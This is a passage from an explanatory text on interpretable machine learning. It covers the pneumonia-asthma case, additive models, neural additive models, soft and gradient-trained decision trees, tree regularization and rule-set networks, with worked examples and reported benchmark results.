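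The asthma story comes from an account written almost two decades later by Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his co-authors. The papers from 1995 and 1997 mention neither the asthma rule nor the decision not to use the network. The later account doesn't mention anyone checking what the network predicted for asthmatics. The network very likely had learned the pattern, though, since several other methods found it in the same data.

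### Why testing could not reveal the problem

Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of asthmatics, because they get intensive care, and that 30% of the asthmatics would die if they were sent home. (The figures for asthmatics are invented.) The training and test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care, so a model that predicts 5% for asthmatics does well on the test, however large the test set is. If doctors then used the model to send asthmatics home, six times as many of them would die. Lipton uses the asthma case to show that acting on a model's predictions can make them wrong.

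Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that failed here. Their records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested this directly, but they rightly considered it unethical.

The rule therefore described hospital patients correctly, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who needs a hospital. A doctor could notice this by reading the rule, whereas no accuracy score could have shown it. But the readable models had learned the same pattern as the other models, so the episode is no evidence that readable models avoid such mistakes. The reader also had to know that asthma is dangerous in a pneumonia patient, and had to come across the rule in one of the 1997 study's rule sets, which contained between 90 and 427 rules.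 When Caruana and colleagues examined the data again in 2015, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had not recognized either problem.

In a talk on transparent machine learning, Caruana (2017) concluded that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients, however accurate it is on test data.

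### Building a model from curves

Caruana and colleagues analyzed the data a second time with a generalized additive model, the sum of curves introduced in the first section. When the outcome is death or survival, the model's link function g converts the probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The sum s can be any number, and p = 1/(1 + e^−s) converts it back into a probability. A risk of 10% corresponds to an s of about −2.2. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The age curve for pneumonia is far from straight. It stays at −0.27 until about age 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

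Statisticians traditionally fitted such curves with splines, which are smooth by design. On the pneumonia data, splines missed details and were about as accurate as logistic regression. The explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small decision trees, each using only one column.

The loan applicants from the first section show how this works. Repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and the model predicts that number directly, without log-odds. Half of the applicants repaid, so the model starts with 0.5 for everyone. The first tree splits on missed payments. Ben, Dev and Grace missed at least two and defaulted, so 0.5 is too high for them by 0.5. For the other five, it is too low by 0.3 on average. The algorithm adds a tenth of each correction to the curve for missed payments, which is now −0.05 for two or more and +0.03 for fewer.

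The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors and splits on income. The best threshold is 33 thousand, and a tenth of the correction is −0.049 below it and +0.016 above it. The algorithm then returns to missed payments and cycles through the columns many times.

Each tree uses only one column, so all the trees for that column add up to a single step-shaped curve. A model may contain millions of trees, but the reader needs only one graph per column. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced to such graphs because a single tree can split on age, blood pressure and cancer together. Caruana and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The graphs show how much the results varied across resamples, so a reader can see where a curve is based on few patients.

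Some effects depend on two columns at once. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer. Among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest, possibly because cancers in young people are a different kind of disease. The pairwise terms from the first section can capture this, and the full model is then

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The algorithm first fits the curves for single columns, then searches for pairs of columns that explain the remaining errors. Caruana and colleagues kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one column on each axis and colour showing the score.

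They also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives AUC on both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

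The additive models match the black boxes here. They beat logistic regression on pneumonia partly because logistic regression was given age and other measurements in broad ranges drawn up by doctors, such as ages 40 to 54. With the same ranges, the additive model's score fell by about 0.01, which was most of its advantage.

The hospital readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study in full. Caruana and colleagues instead list, for each patient, the terms that raise the risk most. For one patient, these were 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. By Lipton's definitions, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

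### Correcting the asthma term

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. An editor can remove the asthma term by setting its score to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

Suppose the model gives asthma a score of −0.40. Kira, an invented patient, is 40 and has asthma, and her other scores add up to zero. The hospital sends home anyone whose risk is below 6%.

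| Asthma score | Kira's total | Predicted risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40, as learned | −2.20 − 0.27 − 0.40 = −2.87 | 5.4% | home |
| 0, term removed | −2.20 − 0.27 = −2.47 | 7.8% | hospital |
| +0.40, redrawn | −2.20 − 0.27 + 0.40 = −2.07 | 11.2% | hospital |

The edit takes seconds, but the right number can't be worked out from the data, which include no asthmatics who stayed at home, so somebody with medical knowledge has to choose it. The old test data can't confirm the choice either. The corrected model would probably do slightly worse on them, since most of the asthmatics in the test set survived. The editor should also look for pairwise terms that involve asthma, because they stay in the model after asthma's own curve is removed.

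Other faults are visible in the graphs but can't be repaired by redrawing a curve. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues discovered that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, so redrawing the curve couldn't separate patients with a normal heart rate from those whose rate wasn't measured.

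### One small network for each input

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) kept the additive form but replaced the trees with neural networks. Each column has its own network, which takes no other input. The model adds the networks' outputs and a constant, and backpropagation trains all the networks together.

One of their standard designs gives each column a network with three hidden layers and about 6,400 weights and constants. Nobody could make sense of these numbers directly, but each network has one input and one output, so a person can run it on every possible value and plot the results as a curve. The plot shows exactly what the network contributes, whereas a post-hoc explanation might differ from the model. A lookup table with the same values could replace the network.

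A tiny version for the loan applicants could use these two networks, where max(0, …) is a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero for negative values:

- income: f₁(x) = −3 + 0.2 · max(0, x − 25) − 0.2 · max(0, x − 45)
- missed payments: f₂(m) = 1 − 0.5 · max(0, m) − 2 · max(0, m − 1)

Grace earns 60 thousand and missed two payments. Her income contributes −3 + 7 − 3 = 1, and her missed payments contribute 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. With a constant of 0.5, the total is −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of repayment, so the model predicts default. The model also predicts correctly for the other seven applicants. The income curve is flat at −3 up to 25 thousand, climbs steadily to +1 at 45 thousand and stays there.

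Real data often contain sudden jumps, and Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks tend to smooth them out. They designed a hidden unit, the exp-centred or ExU unit, that computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where w and b are the weight and constant to be learned and f is the unit's fixed curve. The slope is e^w instead of w. A weight of 3 gives a slope of about 20 and a weight of 4 a slope of about 55, so gradient descent can produce a steep jump with a small change in w. Networks with such units can also fit random noise, and Agarwal and colleagues had to restrain them with several techniques, including switching off random units during training.

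They tested the models on four datasets. For the first two, higher scores are better. For the other two, the table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error, so lower is better.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
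| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

(Agarwal and colleagues describe their AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, a different measure from the one in the pneumonia study, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

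The neural additive model and the explainable boosting machine perform about equally well. Both come close to the black boxes on the two yes-or-no tasks, but not on the tasks with a numerical outcome. The neural additive model's error is 14% larger than the ordinary network's for house prices and 5% larger for credit scores. The neural additive model is still much better than linear regression or a single tree.

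If networks are only as accurate as small trees, the reason to use them has to be flexibility. Gradient descent can train a neural additive model as part of a larger system, or for several related predictions at once. Agarwal and colleagues used one to estimate how much individual Covid-19 patients would benefit from different drugs, with data on more than 3,000 patients. Their graphs suggest that anticoagulants help less as a marker of inflammation rises, while steroids help slightly more. But unless doctors assigned the drugs at random, these curves can mislead in the same way as the asthma term, because the sickest patients may have received different drugs.

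*Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) points out that separate networks may overfit a small dataset, and that networks small enough to avoid this may be too simple to fit the true curve.

### What a sum cannot express

As the loan example showed, single curves can't make one column's effect depend on another. For any two yes-or-no columns a and b, the totals s must therefore satisfy

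s(neither) + s(both) = s(a only) + s(b only)

Suppose two medicines each lower a patient's risk score by 1 when taken alone but raise it by 2 when taken together. A model that adds a separate term for each medicine, and is right about each one alone, must give −2 to patients who take both, so the patients at highest risk get the lowest score. A more flexible curve for either medicine doesn't help, and neither does the link function g, since a higher total always means a higher probability.

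The house prices are probably a real example. The graph for longitude jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and an additive model has to add the same amount to the price of a house in a remote place far north of Los Angeles at the same longitude. The latitude curve can only add or subtract its own fixed amount for each latitude. An ordinary network can learn where the cities are, which may explain much of its lead.

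A pairwise term for longitude and latitude would solve this, and it could be drawn as a map. Effects that depend on three columns are harder to handle. The 46 pneumonia columns give 15,180 possible triples, and a flat heat map can't fully show any of them.

### When inputs overlap

The curves show exactly how the model computes a prediction. People easily mistake them for a description of how the world works, and correlated inputs make that mistake especially risky. Suppose everyone with asthma in a dataset, and nobody else, has an inhaler prescription. If asthma should add 0.6 to the score, the model can split that 0.6 between the two columns in any way.

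| Asthma | Inhaler | Total for an asthmatic |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| +1.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

All three versions make the same predictions for every patient in the data, so they are equally accurate. Someone reading the third would conclude that inhalers save lives. Someone who disagreed and deleted the inhaler term would unintentionally raise every asthmatic's score by a full point.

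Correlations in real data are weaker but cause the same problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated column and retraining the model changes the graphs, much as in Lipton's example of the flu vaccine. Removing the asthma column and retraining may therefore not fix the pneumonia model, because it could then assign the falsely low risk to wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data. Editing the finished asthma curve avoids that, but doesn't correct any falsely low risk the model already assigns to the other columns.

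Even the shape of a single curve may be uncertain. On the intensive-care data, Agarwal and colleagues trained neural additive models with ExU units and with ordinary ones. Both had an AUC of about 0.829, but the graphs from the ExU models were much more jagged, so accuracy doesn't show whether risk really jumps at a certain value. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they don't rule out chance or the influence of other columns. Agarwal and colleagues overlay the curves of several separately trained models to show where the models disagree. If all the models divide a shared effect in the same misleading way, however, the overlaid curves will match and won't reveal the problem.

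### Later models

A standard neural additive model predicts only an expected value, so it can't show whether two patients with the same expected hospital stay have equally uncertain stays. In *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, Thielmann and Kneib (2023) keep the additive form but also predict other properties of the outcome's distribution, such as its spread.

*Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with layers of units that stand for "and" and "or". The paper compares this network with neural additive models and other methods on 22 classification datasets. The neural additive models were about as accurate as boosted trees, a better result than in the original paper. However, the earlier gap was largest on tasks with a numerical outcome, and none of the 22 tasks had one. The best neural additive models had about 861,000 parameters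 on average, compared with roughly 1,000 for the new network.

Carrow and colleagues also object that an additive model explains a prediction only as a list of contributions, which grows with the number of columns and doesn't state conditions such as "income above 30 thousand". That is a fair criticism of the list, but a reader can see on the income graph where the curve rises. Carrow and colleagues' own explanations are rules in plain English, on average 31% shorter than lists of contributions. They are short because they leave out every "or" branch that was false for the case being explained and merge the remaining conditions, so each describes one decision rather than the whole model. Carrow and colleagues concede that the full network can be rather complex.

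## Two ways to give a network the shape of a decision tree

A decision tree can let one input change the effect of another at every branch, which a sum of single-input curves can't do. But gradient descent can't train a tree directly, because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Some researchers replace those answers with graded ones, or approximate the gradients, so that gradient descent can train the tree itself. Others train an ordinary neural network with a penalty that applies when a small tree can't imitate it.

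### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, describe a tree made entirely of soft splits. Every node has one weight for each input, plus a constant. With inputs x, weights w and constant b, the node sends a case to the right with probability

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and to the left with probability 1 − p. The product w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, so every node takes all the inputs into account. A leaf holds a fixed probability for each class. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves bigots, because a leaf gives the same answer to every case without looking at it. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

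Grace, one of the loan applicants from the first section, earns 60 thousand, missed two payments and defaulted. Suppose a tree with two levels has these three nodes, with income in thousands:

- top: z = 0.05 · income − 2 · missed payments
- lower left: z = 0.1 · income − missed payments − 6
- lower right: z = 0.1 · income − missed payments − 3

For Grace, the three values of z are −1, −2 and 1, so the nodes send her right with probabilities of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.73.

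| Leaf | Grace's chance of reaching it | Chance of repayment in the leaf | Contribution to the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64 | 5% | 0.03 |
| left, right | 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.09 | 40% | 0.04 |
| right, left | 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 | 30% | 0.03 |
| right, right | 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20 | 95% | 0.59 |

The most probable leaf gives Grace a 5% chance of repayment. The average over all four leaves, weighted by her chance of reaching each, is 28%. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was slightly more accurate, but they used the single most probable leaf because explaining the average would involve every node in the tree.

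During training, all the leaves count. The loss for one case is

L = −Σ P(leaf) · Σ T(class) · log Q(class)

where P is the chance of reaching the leaf, Q holds the leaf's class probabilities and T is the correct answer. (The formula in the paper has another logarithm around the whole sum. That would be undefined, because the sum is negative, so this version follows the paper's description in words.) Most of Grace's loss comes from the leaf on the far right, which she has only a 20% chance of reaching but which gives default a probability of just 5%. Gradient descent will make her less likely to reach that leaf and raise the leaf's probability of default, even though the leaf plays no part in her prediction.

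A node can get stuck if it sends nearly every case the same way, because its curve is then almost flat and the gradient is close to zero. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty to prevent this. For each node they calculate α, the average share of cases it sends to the right, counting each case in proportion to its chance of reaching the node. The penalty, summed over all nodes, is

C = −λ Σ [0.5 · log α + 0.5 · log(1 − α)]

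where λ sets its strength. It is lowest when α is 0.5. The top node of the loan tree sends 55% of the eight applicants right on average, which costs 0.70 if λ is 1, barely more than the minimum of 0.69. A node that sent 99% of them right would cost 2.31. Further down, an even split makes less sense, because a node may only have to separate two classes, one of them much more common than the other. Frosst and Hinton got better results when they halved the penalty at each level.

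They also multiply z by a constant to make the curve steeper. With a constant of 5, Grace's chance of going right at the top would fall from 27% to under 1%, and the tree would behave almost like an ordinary one.

### Learning from another network's outputs

Frosst and Hinton tested the trees on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one tree on the correct labels. For another, they first trained a neural network and mixed its outputs with the labels to make the training targets, a technique called distillation. A label contains only the correct digit, say 7. The network's output might be 90% for 7 and 9% for 1, which adds the information that this 7 looks a little like a 1.

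Trees benefit from this because their lower nodes learn from few examples. A tree with eight levels has 256 leaves, so MNIST's 60,000 training images average only about 230 per leaf. Frosst and Hinton repeated the experiment on Connect Four positions, where the task is to predict who wins, and on numerical measurements of capital letters.

| Model | Digits | Connect Four | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
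| Soft tree, trained on labels | 94.45% | 78.63% | 78.0% |
| Soft tree, trained with a network's outputs | 96.76% | 80.60% | 81.0% |
| Neural network | 99.21% | not given | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On the digits, distillation closes about half of the gap in accuracy, though the tree still makes four times as many mistakes as the network. On the letters it closes only about a sixth.

After training, Frosst and Hinton discard the network and use the tree to make predictions. The tree is therefore not a post-hoc explanation of the network, and how closely it matches the network doesn't matter.

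Distillation of this kind uses only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that also uses the network's internal values. It can turn a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and it is faster than the best known algorithms for learning trees from data. But it works only if the internal values already represent the paths of a suitable tree, so the result doesn't mean that every network contains a readable tree.

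### What a reader can follow in a soft tree

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each node has 784 weights. The eight-level tree has 255 nodes and about 200,000 weights. Even the eight nodes on a single path have more than 6,000 weights, too many to work through by hand.

People can view the weights as a picture, though, with one shade for each pixel. In a smaller tree with four levels, one node only separates 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the top node separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton take this as a discovery about Connect Four, since the two types of game seem to develop differently.

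These readings are plausible, but they depend on the inputs forming a picture and on the node having a simple function. The letter data do not form a picture, so a reader would see only a list of weights. By Lipton's definitions, a soft tree of this size is not simulatable, and only some of its nodes are decomposable.

Frosst and Hinton explain a prediction by listing the nodes on the path to the most probable leaf and the direction taken at each, but not how close each decision was. Suppose the top node gives a case a 55% chance of going right, where the next node splits it evenly between two leaves. On the left, the next node gives one leaf 90%. That leaf is the most probable, at 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.41, compared with 0.28 for each leaf on the right. The explanation would begin with a left turn, even though the top node gave the right a higher probability.

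### Hard questions with approximate gradients

GradTree produces an ordinary decision tree, in which each question compares one column with one threshold. Marton and colleagues begin with a full tree of fixed depth. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every column, and its question uses the column with the highest score and that column's threshold.

In the loan data, a node might have a score of 1.2 and a threshold of 50 thousand for income, and a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 1.5 for missed payments. Income has the higher score, so the node tests whether income is at least 50 thousand. If training raises the score for missed payments above 1.2, the node tests whether the applicant missed at least 1.5 payments. If the two features shared one threshold, it would test whether the applicant missed at least 50.

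Picking the highest score and answering yes or no are both abrupt steps. GradTree therefore trains with the straight-through gradient from the first section, which keeps the abrupt steps for predictions and uses smooth values only to compute gradients.

Ema earns 48 thousand, just below the threshold of 50 thousand. The smooth curve gives her 0.12, which rounds to 0, so she goes entirely down the wrong branch. For the gradient, the algorithm ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve at that point, about 0.1. The slope isn't zero, so gradient descent can lower the threshold until Ema goes down the correct branch.

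The gradient is therefore computed for a slightly different model from the one that makes the predictions. Marton and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and try to reduce it by first applying a transformation called entmax to the column scores, which sets many of the low ones to exactly zero. The method cannot prove that no better tree exists, whereas CORELS can prove this for rule lists. Marton and colleagues don't aim for the best possible tree on the training data, arguing that searches for one often overfit. The advantage over CART is that gradient descent adjusts all the questions together and can change the top question after the lower ones have changed. At the end, the algorithm prunes the tree to make it smaller.

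Carla, who earns 35 thousand, is also on the wrong side of the threshold, but she is much further from it. The slope of the curve for her is about 0.0000003, so she has practically no influence on where the threshold moves. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *GRANDE*, use a different curve, the softsign:

S(z) = ½ · (z/(1 + |z|) + 1)

Its slope for Carla is about 0.002, several thousand times larger. (In practice they rescale the columns first, so such extreme distances are less common.)

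GRANDE trains an ensemble of many trees all at once and combines their predictions. Each tree uses only some of the columns and some of the training cases. GRANDE gives each leaf its own weight, so a tree's influence depends on the leaf that a case reaches. With a single weight per tree, every tree would have to predict every case fairly well. Suppose one tree puts an applicant in a leaf with weight 2 and a 90% chance of repayment, and another puts her in a leaf with weight 0 and a 30% chance. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the weights into shares of 88% and 12%, so the prediction is 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 30% = 83%. For an applicant who reaches other leaves, the second tree might have the larger share.

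This can help a reader when one small tree has nearly all the weight for a case. But a person can't follow the whole ensemble as they could a single tree, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes GRANDE as a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) keep an ordinary network but change what training optimizes. Networks with different weights often predict about equally well, as in Rudin's Rashomon sets, and a small tree may be able to imitate some of them better than others. Wu and colleagues add a penalty, called tree regularization, that steers training towards networks a small tree can imitate better.

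To calculate the penalty, they run the network on the training inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs. They fit a decision tree to those outputs, not to the true labels, and prune it. Then they count how many questions the tree needs for an average case. In the loan tree from the first section, three applicants need one question and five need two, so the average path length is 13/8, or about 1.6. Training minimizes

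λ · Ω(W) + Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ)

where W stands for the network's weights, Ω(W) is the average path length, yₙ is the true outcome for case n and ŷₙ is the network's prediction. If λ is 0.1, it is worth accepting 0.2 more prediction loss for a network whose tree needs three fewer questions.

Wu and colleagues chose average path length rather than the total number of questions because a tree may need long branches for a few unusual cases and still be quick to use for the rest. In Lipton's terms, average path length measures the work needed for one prediction, not the size of the model.

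Ω(W) has the same problem as a single yes-or-no question. A slight change to the weights usually leaves the tree as it was, and occasionally produces a different one, so there is no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small helper network to estimate the path length. Its input is the complete list of the main network's weights. They save these weights at many points during training, fit a tree each time and record its true path length. The helper then learns from these examples by minimizing

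Σ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights, where Ω̂ is its estimate and j numbers the examples. Because the helper is smooth, backpropagation can calculate how a change in any weight of the main network would change the estimated path length.

The helper has to learn from few examples, typically 50 or 100 sets of weights, each with thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues add random sets of weights and others from different training runs, drop old examples as the main network changes, and retrain the helper regularly. A helper with 25 hidden units worked well, but one with 100 overfitted.

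### Results for hospital patients

Wu and colleagues tested the penalty on recurrent networks, which process a series of measurements one step at a time and carry information from each step to the next. One dataset covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 measurements an hour and five outcomes to predict, such as death in hospital or the need for a ventilator. Another covered 53,236 people with HIV, with 15 outcomes to predict.

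A sepsis network with 100 hidden units predicted the need for a ventilator with an AUC of 0.878 without the penalty. With a moderate penalty, the AUC was 0.881, and the path length, summed over the five outcomes, fell from 94 to 61. A stronger penalty reduced the path length to 48. An ordinary decision tree trained on the data needed 76 questions, and the penalized network had a higher AUC than the tree on four of the five outcomes. When the path length fell to 26, however, the AUC for ventilators dropped to 0.675. The test set had only 294 patients, so the small differences may be due to chance.

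A moderate penalty can also make a network more accurate, probably because it reduces overfitting. For a network predicting which HIV patients' immune-cell counts would drop to dangerous levels, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.698 to 0.726 and lowered the total path length from 67 to 54. An ordinary decision tree had an AUC of 0.594.

A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. One predicted the need for a ventilator from the patient's oxygen supply, breathing rate and blood gases, which he found sensible. The other predicted high death rates for some young patients without organ failure and low rates for some with it. This led to hypotheses about information missing from the data, much as a reader might have questioned the rule about asthma. This is promising, but one specialist's reaction is little evidence of how well doctors in general would use such trees.

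### The dispute over speech

The third dataset contained 6,303 sentences read aloud by 630 people. The task was to predict, at each moment, whether the sound was a stop consonant such as "b" or "g".

Some AI safety researchers found the paper encouraging. They hoped developers could train much more capable networks to be readable, with little or no loss in performance. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett describes regularization as a way to state a preference for certain models, and argues that the preference could be for models people can understand. He notes that Wu and colleagues' networks were much more accurate than simple trees. He doesn't propose tree regularization itself as a safety method, and thinks safety would require something more general.

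Sceptics object that Wu and colleagues' tasks are simple. They say that speech is the task most like those people need neural networks for, and that on it the network reached an AUC of about 0.95 while the decision tree reached only about 0.75.

| Model | AUC | Average path length of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.867 | 59 |
| Network without the penalty | 0.962 | 69 |
| Network, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 47 |
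| Network, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28 |
| Network, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25 |
| Network, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 23 |
| Network, λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17 |

The ordinary tree scored 0.867, so the objection overstates the gap. The 0.75 figure matches a network with a heavy penalty. It may also match smaller ordinary trees, whose scores Wu and colleagues plot but don't list.

Yet the sceptics are right that making the network readable reduces its accuracy here. Wu and colleagues treat a path length of up to 25 as short enough to work through by hand. At that length, the penalized network is no more accurate than an ordinary tree with 59 questions, and a slightly stronger penalty makes it much worse. At 28 questions it beats the ordinary tree, but it ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, compared with 4% for the network without the penalty. The inputs are also technical measurements of the sound, so most readers could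 follow the questions without knowing what they meant.

Wu and colleagues report a hybrid that seems to do much better. It makes basic predictions with a hidden Markov model, an older kind of model that assigns each moment to one of a fixed number of states, and corrects them with a penalized network. On speech, a hybrid with 50 states had an AUC of 0.929 and a path length of only 10. But the path length covers only the correcting network. When the penalty reduced it to zero, the AUC was still 0.913, so most of the accuracy came from the 50-state model, and a reader would have to understand that model too.

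Barnett considers it a crucial flaw that the penalty nearly doubles the training time. On speech, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with the penalty and 2,116 without it. On sepsis, the penalty raised the time from 822 to 2,015 seconds. But the times with the penalty include retraining the helper, which Wu and colleagues did only once every 25 passes. Averaged over all passes, speech took 2,191 seconds per pass, only 4% more than without the penalty, so the loss of accuracy is a more serious problem than the training time.

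### When the tree and the network disagree

The fidelity of Wu and colleagues' trees ranged from 81% for sepsis deaths in hospital to 93% for several other medical outcomes, and was 85% for speech. High fidelity can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If a network predicts survival for 93% of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everybody has a fidelity of 93%.

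If a hospital acts on the network's predictions, a doctor who reads the tree has only a post-hoc explanation. Barnett agrees that a network with the penalty is not strictly simulatable. A reader asked him what to do if something went wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the models disagree, and he had no good answer. The hospital could run both models and mark those cases, so doctors would know when to ignore the tree.

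Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be free to do better on cases that are too difficult for a small tree. That makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but the explanation will then tend to fail on difficult cases, where a doctor is most likely to want it.

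Another reader asked Barnett why anyone should keep the network if the tree is readable. The answer depends on the tree's accuracy, which its fidelity to the network doesn't determine. Suppose the network is right in 90% of cases and the tree agrees with it in 85%. If the network is right every time they disagree, the tree is right in 75% of cases. If the disagreements include all of the network's mistakes, the tree is right in 95%. Wu and colleagues report the network's AUC and the tree's fidelity, but not the tree's accuracy.

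In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) used simple models to imitate networks that predict numbers. Some of these models matched the networks closely but lost the networks' advantage over simpler methods. In several cases, the imitation predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Separate trees for separate groups

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) write in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that an explanation simple enough to understand is unlikely to be faithful to a network for all inputs. They therefore let experts divide the cases into groups, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalize the network unless a separate small tree can imitate it within each group.

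They first tried adding up the path lengths of all the groups. Training could then lower the total by giving everyone in an easy group the same prediction while a difficult group stayed complicated. So they penalized only the group with the longest path length:

Ω(W) = max(Ω₁(W), Ω₂(W), …)

This made training about nine times slower, probably because two groups took turns becoming simpler and more complex. The final version penalizes a few of the most complex groups at a time.

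In Wu and colleagues' test on artificial data with five groups, a network with the original penalty was right in 85% of cases, with an average path length of about 6. Using separate trees raised accuracy to 93% and the average path length to about 8. An intensive-care doctor examined nine trees for patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure. He found the division useful because it matched how he already thought about patients, and suggested also grouping them by whether they were on a ventilator.

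In the first paper, Wu and colleagues reported that training was stable, citing seven of ten runs on an artificial task that produced trees with the same structure. But in their later paper on separate trees, they write that repeated runs of the original method often gave different results, which made it unreliable. This was partly because the tree-fitting software made random choices, so the same network could get a different path length each time. Holding those choices constant reduced the helper's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024.

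Separate trees did little to reduce disagreement with the network. Their fidelity was about 90% on both the intensive-care and the HIV data, almost the same as the single trees' average, although it varied by outcome. Wu and colleagues did not test separate trees on speech, so it's unclear whether they would help there.

*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024), which studies whether a power grid stays stable after a disturbance, also reports a large gap between tree and network. Its tree, which includes nonlinear formulas based on expert knowledge, imitated the network better than a linear tree did. The gap was still large, so the study adds a penalty on average path length.

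A better method for fitting the tree might also help. Wu and colleagues fit their trees greedily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that exact searches for the best tree or rule list could use a black box's outputs in place of the true labels, and would then find the best available balance between fidelity and size. The survey also describes a stricter approach, in which the simple model must give the same output as the original for every possible input. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that one can convert a random forest or boosted trees into a single equivalent tree of the smallest possible size, but even that tree may be too large to read.

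## If-then rules learned as neural network layers

The top question of a decision tree affects every prediction, so GradTree has to train all the questions together. The rules in a rule set are separate, and a two-layer neural network can represent them directly. Each unit in the first layer computes the "and" within one rule, and a single output unit computes the "or" across the rules. After training, people can read the rules off the weights, so they don't need a separate tree that imitates the network.

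### One unit for each rule

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, call their version DR-Net, short for Decision Rules Network. They first turn every column into yes-or-no conditions, such as "age at most 50". A rule unit then computes

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

where xᵢ is 1 if condition i is true and 0 if it is false. The highest possible value of y is 1. The unit reaches it only if every condition with a positive weight is true and every condition with a negative weight is false. In that case the unit outputs 1, and otherwise 0. A positive weight therefore means that the rule requires the condition, a negative weight that it requires the opposite, and a weight of zero that it ignores the condition.

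For the loan applicants from the first section, suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for "income below 45 thousand" and −1.5 for "missed no payments". The unit represents the rule "income below 45 thousand and at least one missed payment". Dev earns 42 thousand and missed two payments, so y = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and the rule applies. Carla earns 35 thousand and missed none, so y = 2 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5 and the rule doesn't apply. A reader needs only the signs of the weights, because a weight of 20 instead of 2 would give the same rule.

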